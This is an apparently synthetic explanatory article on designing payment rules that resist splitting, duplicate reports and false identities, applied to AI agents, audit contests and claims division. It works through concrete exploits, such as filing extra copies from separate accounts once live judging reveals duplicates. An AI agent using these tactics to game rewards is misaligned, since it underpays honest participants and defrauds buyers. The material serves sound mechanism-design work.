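# Designing reward and payment rules that AI agents cannot game by splitting tasks or identities

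## What splitting and false names are, and what a payment rule can see

A payment rule is open to splitting when someone can earn more from the same work by cutting it into pieces. It is open to false names when someone can earn more by taking part under several names. *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2003) traces one version of the problem to a 1982 paper by O'Neill on dividing what remains of a bankrupt firm among its creditors. Computer scientists later found the problem in peer-to-peer networks, internet auctions and online votes. It now matters for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision and that one person can run in large numbers.

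Suppose a company offers $900 for a week of testing a new program and splits the money equally among the accounts that take part. Three people take part with one account each, and each gets $300. Then one of them registers two more accounts, which do nothing. The pot and the testing are the same, but the list now has five accounts, so each gets $180. The owner of three accounts collects $540, and the two honest owners drop from $300 to $180 each.

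An owner who holds k accounts against two honest ones takes k/(k + 2) of the pot, which is half with two accounts and three quarters with six. If the honest owners also hold three accounts each, the nine accounts get $100 apiece, so every owner is back at $300 and the six extra accounts serve no purpose.

### Terms

An *operator* is the person, organisation or autonomous system that controls one or more agents and keeps what they earn. An *identity* is an account or name that appears in the record, and one operator may hold many. A *payment rule* is a function, fixed in advance, that maps what the record holds (work, bids, scores, identities) to payments, credit or reward. The *manipulation gain* is the total paid to an operator's identities after a manipulation, minus what the operator would have earned without it. In the testing case, the gain is $540 − $300 = $240. *Quotient Semivalues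 for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), a study of payment for the data that trains AI models, also uses the ratio of the first amount to the second, which here is 1.8.

The rule takes identities as its input, but the gain goes to the operators who control them. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) models this for an auction in which each bidder has a private set of identifiers, no two bidders' sets overlap, and the auctioneer does not know which identifiers belong to the same bidder.

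Mechanism design, the branch of economics that constructs rules for self-interested participants, traditionally treats every identity as a separate participant and states its guarantees for identities, as *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) points out. One such guarantee is that a rule is *strategyproof*, meaning that no participant with a single identity can gain by misreporting values or costs. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, since nobody gains by voting for the option they like less. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) shows how easily false names can defeat such a vote. Suppose one voter prefers A and two prefer B, so B should win. If the voter who prefers A opens two more accounts and votes from all three, A wins three to two.

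A rule is *false-name-proof*, or *Sybil-proof*, if no operator can gain by acting under several identities instead of one. It is *split-proof* if no operator can gain by cutting one job, claim or step into several, and *merge-proof* if no operator can gain by joining several into one. Usage varies between papers, so it helps to check which definition a theorem uses. For example, Yokoo and colleagues call an auction false-name-proof only if bidding truthfully under one name is every bidder's best strategy whatever the others do, which also makes it strategyproof.

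A rule can easily be immune to gaming if it doesn't have to do anything else well. A rule that pays nobody is immune, and so is an election decided by a coin toss. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a slightly better false-name-proof voting rule, in which an option wins if every vote cast is for it, and a coin toss decides otherwise. If 100 people vote for A and one votes for B, A wins half the time. With two options, this is roughly as close as any false-name-proof rule can get to majority voting.

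So a rule needs other properties as well. It is *efficient* if the outcome has the highest attainable total value or the lowest attainable total cost. It is *budget-balanced* if payments add up exactly to the amount to be shared, and *budget-feasible* if they never exceed it. It is *individually rational* if nobody does worse by taking part than by staying out. Economists who study the division of claims sometimes use these words differently. Ju and colleagues, for example, use "efficiency" to mean budget balance. The equal split of the $900 is budget-balanced, but it is still open to false names.

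### Four manipulations

Suppose an operator's agent has written one 600-line patch for a software project. The operator can cut the work into three 200-line patches and file them under one name, or disguise the owner by filing them from three accounts. The operator can also copy the output by filing the patch again with the variables renamed, or add helpers that do nothing by listing two idle agents as co-authors. A fee per patch rewards cutting and copying. A bonus for each contributor's first patch rewards disguise, and equal shares for all co-authors reward idle helpers, as in the testing case.

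If the rule instead pays one dollar per line, three patches of 200 lines earn the same as one patch of 600 lines, whether they come from one account or three, and a co-author with no lines gets nothing. But the renamed copy earns another $600.

A duplicate detector helps against copying but not against the other manipulations. Burnat and Davidson make this distinction for data sellers. Comparing examples can reveal that a seller has submitted the same ones, or close variants, under several names. But if the seller divides one dataset into parts that don't overlap, only evidence about the accounts themselves (shared ownership, similar behaviour, licence records) can link them.

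Even copying is not always visible. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), which studies when several agents' reports count as separate evidence, notes that identical reports can come from independent observations and that very different reports can be reworkings of a single observation. Its main theorem is that no method that uses only the reports can tell these cases apart in general. Two agents that find the same bug independently may well submit nearly identical patches, and a rule that pays only once for both will underpay one honest operator.

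Testing a payment rule only on a fixed set of accounts can miss its weakness to splitting, as equal division shows. Ju and colleagues observe that, when the set is fixed, no group can raise its total by shifting claims among its members, because the size of a claim does not affect what anyone gets. But an agent that can open new accounts can gain, because equal division pays a full share even to an account with no claim. Ju and colleagues prove that, with at least three potential claimants, every rule immune to both merging and splitting must pay such an account nothing.

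A rule that discourages splitting can encourage merging. Moulin (2004), in *Split-Proof Probabilistic Scheduling*, explains that when a shared computer serves the shortest jobs first, a user can finish a long job sooner by submitting it in pieces under aliases. If the computer serves the longest jobs first, users gain by merging jobs instead. Cash transfers between users do not fully solve this problem. *On Scheduling Fees to Prevent Merging, Splitting, and Transferring of Jobs* proves that when the server runs the shortest jobs first and can measure a job's length but not identify its owner, no scheme of transfers is both split-proof and merge-proof.

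Team credit has a similar problem. One remedy for false names is to credit the components that people bring, regardless of which accounts hold them, so that spreading components over more accounts changes nothing. Conitzer and Yokoo give an example in which this remedy rewards hiding a component. Suppose a product needs component C and either A or B, and is worth $600. The Shapley value, which is a contributor's marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the team could have been assembled, gives $100 each to A and B and $400 to C. An operator who owns A and B therefore gets $200. If that operator conceals A, then B is as indispensable as C and each earns $300, so the operator gains $100.

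A mechanism called false-name-proof may prevent only some uses of false names. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) deals with a buyer who needs a set of parts that work together, such as the links of a route through a network. The owner of one link can pretend it is a chain of links with different owners, and someone who owns several links can bid for each under a different name. The paper's main mechanism prevents the pretended chain, but it applies only when each seller owns exactly one part, and the paper describes the general case as challenging.

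### Why the record does not show who owns an account

Much of this would be unnecessary if a payment rule could take each account's true owner as an input. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that this information is practically impossible to get in an open network. In his model, a computer deals with strangers only through messages. It can learn that two names belong to different machines from a trusted agency, from its own tests, or from reports by names it has already accepted. Without the agency, its only direct test is to demand something that one machine could not do alone. For example, it might ask every name at the same time to solve a separate puzzle or to store a large block of data that cannot be compressed.

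Douceur then proves four limits on such tests:

- A machine with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ρ participants.
- If the tests do not all run at the same time, there is no limit to the number of names. The machine passes one test, frees its processor, and takes the next test under a new name.
- If q accepted names are enough to vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who obtains q names can admit as many more as it likes.
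- If honest participants run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can show a different name to each group of q testers. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 50, that makes 20 names.

A system can ensure that each name belongs to a different participant only if an authority certifies the names, or if all participants have nearly equal amounts of a scarce resource and are all tested at the same time. Douceur thought the second condition was unrealistic for any large system. The authority can be implicit. For example, one storage system of the time identified machines partly by their internet addresses, so it depended on the body that allocates those addresses. Douceur warned that a proposed privacy feature in a newer version of the address system would remove much of that protection, although the feature's designers did not have the storage system in mind.

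The limit on resources matters a great deal for AI agents. If a test is easy enough for a hobbyist with one rented processor to pass, a firm with a thousand processors can pass it about a thousand times.

Conitzer and Yokoo discuss several partial defences, including limits on accounts per internet address and puzzles that people solve more easily than programs, and conclude that some of them prevent registration on a huge scale. That may be enough against spam but is often not enough for a payment rule, because a manipulation can need only a few names, as with the tester with the $900 pot, who needed two. Conitzer and Yokoo therefore assume that multiple entry is possible and look for rules under which it gains nothing. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig, 2023) likewise assumes that the mechanism cannot observe how many players there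 are and has to rely on what they report. Deposits, fees and ownership checks can tie identities to owners, though they cost money or reduce privacy. Without them, the rule can use only the record.

### What changes with AI agents

Mazorra Roig notes that most of the literature on false names assumes that an extra identity costs nothing. This is a simplification for people, who have to open and use each account, but it is close to the truth for AI agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) puts the marginal cost of duplicating an agent's capabilities near zero, and adds that the biometric and social checks used to verify that an account belongs to one human do not carry over to software. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, observe that creating, operating and coordinating many identities can be automated, and that none of them needs an accountable person or firm behind it.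 Agents also multiply in ordinary work, because an agent called an *orchestrator* can start others, called *sub-agents*, to do parts of a task. The number of agents may therefore be a poor guide to the number of operators even when nobody is cheating.

One person could run many agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in early 2026. Agents on the site post, comment, vote and build up a reputation score called karma. The security firm Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone, and reported the fault on January 31. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* says the database listed 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. The site didn't limit the rate of registration, so anyone could create millions of agents with a simple loop. It also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with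 a script.

The average of 88 accounts per owner may be misleading. Nagli, one of the Wiz researchers, told Fortune (2026) that he had directed his own AI agent to register a million users. If all of those are among the 1.5 million, the remaining half million average about 30 per owner. Many accounts were probably also idle, since *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted roughly 185,000 active agents in a dataset of more than 4 million posts.

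*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites the Moltbook ratio as some evidence of identity fabrication. That reading is a little strong, since a person may openly run several agents, and the ratio doesn't show how many owners were hiding anything. It also doesn't show that anyone earned money this way, but it does show that one operator with one agent could produce a million names on a live platform. Any rule that paid per registered account there would have paid for those names.

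Other parts of the theory fit AI agents less well. Yokoo and colleagues assume that no bidder can act as another real bidder, but an attacker may compromise other people's agents and act through them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* counts this as a form of Sybil attack. Agents with different owners may also collude, and a false-name-proof rule need not prevent this. Yokoo and colleagues show that a rule can be false-name-proof without resisting joint misreporting by a group, and vice versa.

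The theorems also assume that operators maximise their own gain. In the auction model, a bidder maximises the total value of the goods and money that reach all of its names. An AI agent's goals may be unclear, even to the people who deployed it, and some agents learn to split work without any intent to defraud. A proof that splitting is unprofitable is therefore a poor guide to whether agents will split. The bound on payments still holds whatever the agent's motive, because if the manipulation gain is never above zero, no arrangement of names can bring in more money. Claims about efficiency are less secure, since they usually depend on participants choosing the strategy that benefits them most. An agent that bids under two names for no good reason may gain nothing and still take the goods from someone who valued them more.

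## Testing a payment rule for profitable splits and copies

A designer can check a payment rule for these weaknesses before anyone uses it. The check has five steps:

1. List everything that the rule counts, such as jobs, reports, accounts or ranks.
2. Write an operator's total pay as a function of the number of pieces, copies and identities it uses, given what everyone else has entered.
3. Subtract what the operator would earn with one piece, one copy and one identity. The result is the manipulation gain.
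4. Look for any case in which the gain is positive.
5. Work out who loses in that case: the buyer, or other participants.

One positive case in step 4 proves that operators can game the rule. If the search finds none, there may still be positive cases it didn't cover, so a guarantee requires an inequality that holds for every possible case.

Security-audit contests are a good worked example because one contest platform wrote a formula to stop people from submitting copies, and the formula fails the test.

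### The duplicate penalty

In an audit contest, a project publishes its code, offers a prize pool, and lets anyone report security bugs for a few weeks. The code usually consists of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. The platform Code4rena invented the format and at first let anonymous users register freely, so one person could easily enter under several names. Drastic Watermelon (2025), in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, explains that Code4rena responded with a formula that reduces the points for a bug as more people report it. If there are n reports of the same bug, each report earns

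0.9^(n−1) / n points.

Code4rena then multiplies the result by 10 for a high-severity bug and by 3 for a medium one. The multiplier doesn't affect whether copying is profitable, so the figures below omit it.

The formula counts reports, but Code4rena treats several reports of a bug from one account as a single report. An operator who wants to be counted twice therefore needs a second account. Suppose other people have filed m reports of a bug and the operator files k, each from a different account. If p(n) is the number of points per report when there are n reports, the operator earns k × p(m + k). With one report it would have earned p(m + 1), so the manipulation gain is

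k × p(m + k) − p(m + 1).

If two other people have reported a bug, the operator earns 0.81/3 = 0.270 points by filing one report. If it files three reports, making five in total, it earns 3 × 0.6561/5 = 0.394 points, 46% more. Each of the two honest finders then earns 0.131 points instead of 0.270.

The contest platform Sherlock adopted the same formula, but its reasoning overlooks how copying changes the operator's share of the score. *How to Score Issue Points in a Contest* argues that the formula penalises copying because the combined score for a bug is lower when several people report it. In the example, copying does lower the combined score from 0.81 to 0.656, but it also raises the operator's share from one third to three fifths, so the operator still gains. The argument only works when nobody else found the bug, because the operator then already has the whole score.

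The table gives the operator's total points under the original factor of 0.9 and under 0.85, which Code4rena adopted later.

| Reports by others | 0.9: one report | 0.9: two | 0.9: three | 0.85: one report | 0.85: two | 0.85: three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 1.000 | 0.850 | 0.723 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.540 | 0.547 | 0.425 | 0.482 | 0.461 |
| 2 | 0.270 | 0.365 | 0.394 | 0.241 | 0.307 | 0.313 |

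Submitting duplicate reports of a bug that nobody else found always loses points. If at least one other person has reported the bug, an operator earns more under the 0.9 factor with two to six accounts than with one. Drastic Watermelon tabulated every combination up to 19 reports and found that the largest gain is 0.124 points, which occurs when an operator submits three of five reports or four of six.

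Code4rena's *Awarding* confirms the factor of 0.85. The change reduces the largest gain to 0.072 points, and only two or three accounts are now sure to earn more than one account whenever someone else has found the bug. Copying is still profitable, even with the 30% bonus that Code4rena gives to the best report of each bug. For example, an operator whose report of a high-severity bug wins the bonus either way gets 3.13 points by submitting one of three reports and 3.45 by submitting three of five.

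This was Code4rena's last version of the rule, because the platform decided in 2026 to shut down, according to AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena's 'wardens'* (2026). Sherlock has replaced its contests with another product. HackenProof's *[CA] Bounty Distribution Rules* still uses the original factor of 0.9 and states that reporting a bug from several accounts brings no extra money.

A platform that pays AI agents for audit findings uses a different penalty with the same flaw. Under AgentArena's *Reward Distribution*, a high-severity bug starts with a weight of 16, loses 1 for each duplicate, and shares the remainder equally among the agents that found it. If one other agent has found the bug, an operator who submits one report gets 15/2 = 7.5, while an operator who submits two through separate agents gets two thirds of 14, or 9.33. The weight stops falling at 4, so after twelve duplicates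 further copies carry no penalty. An operator running several agents on the same model could gain this way unintentionally, since those agents may well find the same bugs.

Anyone who runs this test should take the formula from the program that computes the payments, because published descriptions can be wrong. On one page of its documentation, Cantina, another contest platform, divides the full points by 1 + 0.8(n − 1). Under that formula, even copying a report of a bug that nobody else found would be profitable, since the two reports would earn 2/1.8 = 1.11 points instead of 1. Cantina's *Competition Participation* multiplies the points by 0.9^(n−1) without dividing by n, which would give the two reports 1.8 points in total. Yet both pages include an example in which three people report a 10-point bug and get 2.7 points each, which matches Code4rena's original formula but neither of the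 printed ones.

### What the operator knows

An operator who submits a copy of a bug report has to guess whether anyone else will report the same bug. This example assumes at most one other report. Under the 0.9 factor, using a second account loses the operator 0.10 points if nobody else reports the bug and gains 0.09 if someone does. Copying is therefore profitable on average when the chance of another report is above 0.10/0.19, or about 53%. Under the 0.85 factor, the loss is 0.15 and the gain is 0.057, so the threshold rises to 73%. Raising this threshold is probably the most useful effect of the lower factor.

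With live judging, an operator doesn't have to guess which bugs will have duplicates. Some platforms classify reports while the contest is still open, and according to HackenProof's *Judging / Triaging*, review starts as soon as a report arrives. Drastic Watermelon describes an exploit in which the operator files each bug once, waits to see which ones the judges mark as duplicates, and then files more copies of only those. If a high-severity bug has three reports, including the operator's own, two more copies raise the operator's score from 2.7 points to 3.9. Further honest reports can't turn this into a loss, because the operator's relative gain from a given number of copies grows with the number of other reports.

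Code4rena has reduced the number of bugs that are easily predicted to be duplicates by running V12, an AI auditing tool from its parent company Zellic, on the code, publishing its findings, and paying nothing for them. It also forbids alternate accounts, rejects reports that look like direct copies, and may ask for proof of identity. Drastic Watermelon thinks such obstacles protect the contests better than the formula does, because one person has to pass as several, with different writing styles and believable timing. That was reasonable for human auditors, but having to write in different styles is a much weaker obstacle for AI agents, since an operator can have each agent examine the code and write its report separately.

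### The halving condition

If the buyer pays a fixed price per point, the formula can be repaired by making each additional report cut the points per report by at least half. An operator who files k reports instead of one adds k − 1 reports, so the points per report fall to at most p(m + 1)/2^(k−1). The operator's total is then at most k/2^(k−1) times what one report would have earned. Since k never exceeds 2^(k−1) (compare 1, 2, 3, 4 with 1, 2, 4, 8), copying never increases the operator's earnings.

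The condition is also necessary. If adding one report leaves each report with more than half the points it earned before, an operator who filed one of the existing reports gains by filing a second.

Code4rena's original formula meets the condition only for the first duplicate. Going from one report to two multiplies the points per report by 0.45, and going from two to three multiplies them by 0.6. The multiplier approaches 0.9 as the number of reports grows. If the formula keeps its division by n, its 0.9 factor has to be lowered to 0.5 or less to meet the condition for every number of reports.

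The most generous rule that meets the condition pays 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on per report. Its cost falls on honest people who find the same bug independently. Suppose a bug is worth $1,000:

| Honest finders | Each gets, halving rule | Buyer pays in total | Each gets, 0.9 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $500 | $1,000 | $450 |
| 3 | $250 | $750 | $270 |
| 5 | $62.50 | $312.50 | $131 |
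| 10 | $1.95 | $19.53 | $39 |

With two finders the halving rule costs nothing compared with an equal split, but with ten it pays almost nothing for a valid report.

Honest duplicates are common in these contests. In *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics*, Consensys Diligence looked at about three years of Code4rena's results and computed, for each contest, the smallest group of participants who together found every bug. Everyone outside that group had found only bugs that someone in it also found. The number of participants with findings almost doubled over the period, while the smallest group stayed about the same size. A rule that treats duplicates as suspicious will therefore underpay many people who did real work.

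Exact halving also lets an operator cut a rival's pay without losing any of its own. If an operator and one rival have each reported the same $1,000 bug, a second copy from the operator leaves its total at $500 but cuts the rival's pay from $500 to $250. An operator might do this to outrank the rival. To make copying lose money, the rule has to cut the reward per report by more than half, which is even harder on honest finders.

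### Why the repair fails with a fixed pot

Audit contests usually divide a fixed prize pool in proportion to points instead of paying a fixed price per point, so the halving condition no longer prevents profitable copies. Suppose a contest turns up only one bug, and the operator and one rival have each reported it. Both reports earn the same points, so each gets half of the pool. If the operator files a second copy, it has two of the three equal reports, and its share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. No decay factor can prevent this, because the factor reduces the points for all three reports equally and leaves their shares unchanged.

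HackenProof's documentation describes almost exactly this case. In a contest with one high-severity bug and two reports of it, each person gets half of the high-severity budget. Either of them could have received two thirds by reporting the bug again from a second account. HackenProof also keeps a separate pool for each severity level, which makes a pool more likely to contain only one bug.

Other bugs in the same pot weaken the effect but don't remove it. Let T be the points that other people have earned on other bugs. Under the halving rule, an operator that has one rival and files one report gets a share of 0.5/(T + 1). If it files two reports, it still has 0.5 points, but the total for the bug drops from 1 to 0.75, so its share rises to 0.5/(T + 0.75). The share rises for any value of T because the penalty reduces the total number of points, which makes each remaining point worth more.

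Code4rena's *Historical info* gives the full results of one contest, the audit of a project called Numoen, which is enough to estimate the gain in money. The pool for serious bugs was 42,500 USDC (a digital token that tracks the dollar) and the factor was 0.9. Five people reported the same medium-severity bug. The best report earned 693 USDC and the other four earned 533 each. If one of those four had filed a second copy from another account, and had earned nothing else in the contest, they would have received about 806 in total under the same rules, or about 996 with five accounts. The sponsor would have paid the same amount in every case. The other finders of that bug would have lost money, and people who found only other bugs would have gained slightly.

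HackenProof's assurance about multiple accounts also fails on its own example, which has a pool of $40,000 and three bugs. One person reported the first bug, two reported the second and three reported the third. Under the printed formula, each finder of the second bug gets about $6,640 and could raise that to about $8,240 by adding a second account. The example's arithmetic differs from the formula because it divides by the number of finders twice. Calculated that way, a second account doesn't benefit a finder of the second bug, but one extra account would still raise the payment to a finder of the third bug from $2,093 to $2,233.

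### Paying only for the first report

A simpler rule pays the full value of a bug to whoever reports it first. Copies then earn an operator nothing extra, because every report after the first gets zero. This also works with a fixed pot, since the bug is worth the same number of points however many reports there are. Hats Protocol's *On-Chain Audit Competitions* uses this rule. Rao explains in *Does it matter who submitted the finding first?* that Cantina uses it for bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay for bugs, but not for its contests.

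This rule pays honest finders more as a group than the halving rule does. If five people find a $1,000 bug and each is equally likely to be first, each can expect $200 on average, against $62.50 under the halving rule. However, four of them get nothing. The rule also rewards speed, which encourages hasty reports, and someone who expects to be slower may not look at all. Among AI agents, the operator with the most computing power would probably win many of the races, although it would do so even under a single name. Choosing the paid report at random would avoid the race but bring back the original problem, because each extra copy would increase the operator's chance of being paid.

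### Manipulations that the calculation can miss

All of these results assume that the judges correctly recognise two reports of the same bug. If an operator files two symptoms of one bug as different bugs and the judges accept both, the operator earns 2 points instead of 1 under the original formula. Paying only for the first report of each bug doesn't prevent this. The gain is larger than any from copying a report of a single bug. Code4rena treats two findings as duplicates if a reasonable fix to the underlying fault of one would also stop the other, but judges have to apply this definition case by case.

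The test finds only the manipulations the tester thinks of. For example, Code4rena also gives a bonus of 10% of the pool to the participant with the best score for rare bugs, and that score counts only bugs with fewer than five reports. An operator can file a fifth report of a bug to remove it from the scores of everyone who found it. This manipulation can't be seen from the points formula, which is why step 1 is to list everything the rule counts. Buyers can cheat too. Under the halving rule with a fixed price, a buyer who secretly files a third report of a $1,000 bug pays the two honest finders $500 in total instead of $1,000.

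The calculation also holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. If all three finders of a bug use three accounts each, there are nine reports, and under the 0.9 formula each person gets 0.143 points instead of the 0.270 they would get with one account each. But if the others keep three accounts, no one gains by going back to one, and each could do slightly better with five. A positive gain shows that honest reporting is unstable, but it doesn't predict what participants will end up doing.

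The proof of the halving condition avoids part of this problem because it holds for any number of other reports, whoever filed them. But it assumes that people keep looking for bugs when their pay falls. Consensys Diligence read its data as showing that additional participants still added some value after the most skilled ones. If so, a penalty that drives away people who often file duplicates would also make the buyer miss some bugs that only those people would have found.

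## Paying by quantity and dividing a fixed pot

Splitting a job, unlike copying work, adds no lines, hours or words, so paying a flat rate per unit gives nobody a reason to split or combine jobs. This is essentially the only payment rule with that property. For a fixed pot, the equivalent rule is to divide the money in proportion to quantity.

### Why only a flat rate is safe

Suppose a rule pays f(q) for a job of size q and pays for each job separately. The rule is split-proof if f(a) + f(b) is never more than f(a + b), and merge-proof if f(a) + f(b) is never less. A rule with both properties must therefore satisfy

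f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b)

for all sizes a and b. Mathematicians call such a function additive.

Let r be the pay for a job of size 1. Three such jobs make a job of size 3, which must pay 3r. Two jobs of size 1/2 make a job of size 1, so each must pay r/2. In the same way, every fractional size m/n pays r × m/n. The remaining sizes, such as √2, also require that pay is never negative. A larger job then never pays less than a smaller one, because the extra part earns zero or more. The pay for √2 therefore lies between the pay for any fraction below it and the pay for any fraction above it. Those fractions can be arbitrarily close to √2, so the pay must be r√2. The same argument applies to the other remaining sizes, so f(q) = rq for every size q.

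If the rule measures several quantities, the argument applies to each separately. A rule that counts tests and lines of code can pay $2 per test and 10 cents per line, but it can't make the price of a line depend on the number of tests.

A designer who needs to prevent only splitting or only merging has more freedom. Deducting $5 from the pay for every job (with a floor of zero) is split-proof, because two jobs lose $10, but it rewards merging. Paying the square root of a job's size is merge-proof but rewards splitting. Splitting is usually the more urgent problem, because operators can split their own work without help, while different operators who merge their work have to agree on how to share the pay. However, an operator that runs a hundred agents can merge their work as easily as split it.

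The argument also needs rewards that add up, as money does; waiting time in a queue does not, so shared computers need other rules.

### Dividing a fixed pot

With a fixed pot, one account's pay depends on what the others claim, so there is no separate price list f. Economists model this as a *claims problem*, in which each account has a claim, such as an invoice for work done, and the claims add up to at least the pot. A rule gives each account an award between zero and its claim, and the awards add up to the pot.

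The *equal-awards* rule pays every account the same amount, except that no account gets more than it claims. If two operators claim 60 and 40 from a pot of 60, each gets 30. If the first operator splits its claim into two claims of 30 from separate accounts, each of the three accounts gets 20, so that operator gets 40. With k equal pieces it gets 60k/(k + 1), which approaches the whole pot as k grows.

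The *equal-losses* rule takes the same amount off every claim, but never more than the claim itself. The claims exceed the pot by 40, so each account loses 20 and the awards are 40 and 20. If the larger claimant splits its claim into two claims of 30, the three accounts lose 13.33 each, and its total award falls from 40 to 33.33. But two operators who each claim 30 could gain by merging, since their joint award would rise from 33.33 to 40.

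Proportional division pays 60% of every claim, so claims of 60 and 40 receive 36 and 24. If the first claimant splits its claim into two claims of 30, each receives 18, and the total is still 36.

No other rule has this property if at least three accounts are possible and the rule pays out the whole pot, never pays a negative amount and does not depend on the names of the accounts. Three accounts are needed because, with only two, nobody could split a claim while a rival was present.

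The proof reduces the problem to the flat-rate case. With the pot E and the total of all claims C fixed, consider an account with claim c. If all the other accounts merge into one, the merged account gets what they got together, because the rule is both split-proof and merge-proof. The first account's award therefore doesn't change, so it depends only on c and can be written as f(c). Now compare three accounts claiming a, b and the rest with two accounts claiming a + b and the rest. The account that claims the rest gets the same in both cases, so f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b). By the earlier argument, f is a flat rate. A single account that claims everything gets the whole pot, so the rate is E/C.

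Even the condition on names is unnecessary if no award can exceed the claim, by an argument in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (Schlegel, 2026). A spare account with a claim of zero must get nothing. Merging a real account into the spare one moves the claim to a new name, and the award can't change.

O'Neill's 1982 paper on bankrupt firms used immunity to merging and splitting to single out the proportional rule, and later work weakened the assumptions. Ju and colleagues (2007 version) extended the analysis to claims with several dimensions. *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems* (Calleja et al., 2022) shows that, when claims are positive fractions, any rule that resists merging and splitting by identical accounts must be proportional. To cover all claims, the theorem also requires awards to rise with claims or to change smoothly with them. The result matters for AI agents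 because running several copies of one agent on equal shares of a job is probably the easiest way to split it.

### Rules that are safe in one direction

*Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (de Frutos, 1999) identifies which rules in a broad class, called parametric rules, have only one half of the property. In 2000 Moulin studied rules with two further properties. First, any two accounts divide their joint award as they would if they were alone. Second, if the pot turns out larger or smaller than announced, dividing it in stages gives the same result as dividing it at once. He found that if equal claims must also get equal awards and only relative sizes matter, three rules remain: equal awards, proportional division and equal losses.

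Schlegel drops the condition that only relative sizes matter and obtains a continuous family that connects the three. Each member has a number θ and converts a claim c into

φ(c) = (e^(θc) − 1)/θ.

The award x satisfies φ(x) = λφ(c), where λ is the same for every account and as large as the pot allows. As θ approaches zero, φ(c) approaches c and the rule becomes proportional. Very negative values of θ give equal awards, and very large values give equal losses. Schlegel proves that a rule in this family is merge-proof exactly when θ ≤ 0 and split-proof exactly when θ ≥ 0. The table shows the awards under five of these rules for the claims of 60 and 40.

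| Rule | Award to 60 | Award to 40 | Total for 60 split into 30 + 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| θ = −0.05 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 37.4 |
| Proportional (θ = 0) | 36 | 24 | 36 |
| θ = 0.05 | 38.4 | 21.6 | 34.7 |
| Equal losses | 40 | 20 | 33.3 |

Rules that pay small claims a higher percentage than large ones can be gamed by splitting, and those that pay large claims a higher percentage can be gamed by merging. With θ = 0.05, for example, the large claim is paid at 64% and the small one at 54%, which rewards merging. A designer who uses this family of rules and wants to favour small contributors needs another way to stop a large contributor from posing as several small ones.

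### Splitting a claim along with a deposit

One way is to make awards depend on something scarce that the operator has to divide along with the claim. Futures exchanges face this problem when a trader's losses exceed its funds. The exchange then reduces the positions of profitable traders on the other side and needs a rule for how much each account keeps. One rule sets a common limit on leverage, the size of a position relative to the trader's own money behind it, and reduces every account above the limit. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) proves that a trader can't reduce its total loss of positions by splitting an account, and may lose more. The trader has to divide the money as well as the position, so the highest leverage among the new accounts is at least as high as before.

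This rule is a weighted version of equal awards, which is the rule in the table most open to splitting. *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) proves that weighted equal awards are split-proof as long as a combined account weighs at least as much as its parts combined. In the pay example, suppose each operator's weight is its deposit of $10. The awards are still 30 and 30. If the operator claiming 60 splits into two accounts, each account has a deposit of only $5 and gets 15, so the operator's total stays at 30.

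Operators can still gain by merging accounts. Suppose the first operator had put $8 behind a claim of 5 and $2 behind a claim of 55. It would get only 20 in total, and merging the two accounts would raise this to 30. Proportional division remains the only rule in Schlegel and Mamageishvili's class under which operators can't gain by either splitting or merging. The deposit also lets an operator with more money to deposit get a larger award for the same work.

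### Several pots

Some tasks draw on more than one budget. *On proportionality in multi-issue problems with crossed claims* (Acosta-Vega, Algaba and Sánchez-Soriano, 2022) extends proportional division to accounts that make a single claim on one or more pots and need the same amount from each. The rule pays every account a rising percentage of its claim until one pot is empty. Accounts that need that pot then receive nothing more, while payments to the others continue to rise.

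Suppose the first pot holds 60 and the second 30. Account A claims 60 from the first pot, B claims 40 from each, and C claims 40 from the second. The second pot runs out when everyone has 37.5% of their claim, which leaves B and C with 15 from each pot they claimed. A then takes what remains in the first pot and finishes with 45. If B splits into two accounts that each claim 20 from both pots, each account gets 7.5 from each pot, so B's total is still 15 per pot and A and C receive the same amounts as before.

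Acosta-Vega and colleagues prove that this holds for every split in which the pieces draw on the same pots as the original claim. The proof doesn't cover an operator who can choose which pot to charge for each piece of work. If a buyer has separate budgets for testing and documentation, for example, someone has to check which budget a piece of work belongs to.

### Block rewards

Bitcoin is a large working example of proportional pay. Its miners are computers that guess solutions to a puzzle, and the first to find one adds a block of transactions to the record and collects a reward. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its hash rate, the number of guesses it makes per second. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, asked whether any other rule would work as well. They treat the reward as a pot of 1 and consider every rule that turns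 hash rates into expected shares. They prove that the proportional rule is the only one with all of these properties:

- Shares are never negative, and they add up to 1.
- Shares do not depend on the miners' names.
- A miner can't gain by dividing its hash rate among several accounts or by leaving some of it unused.
- If a group mines as one account and shares the reward in proportion to hash rate, at least one member fails to gain.

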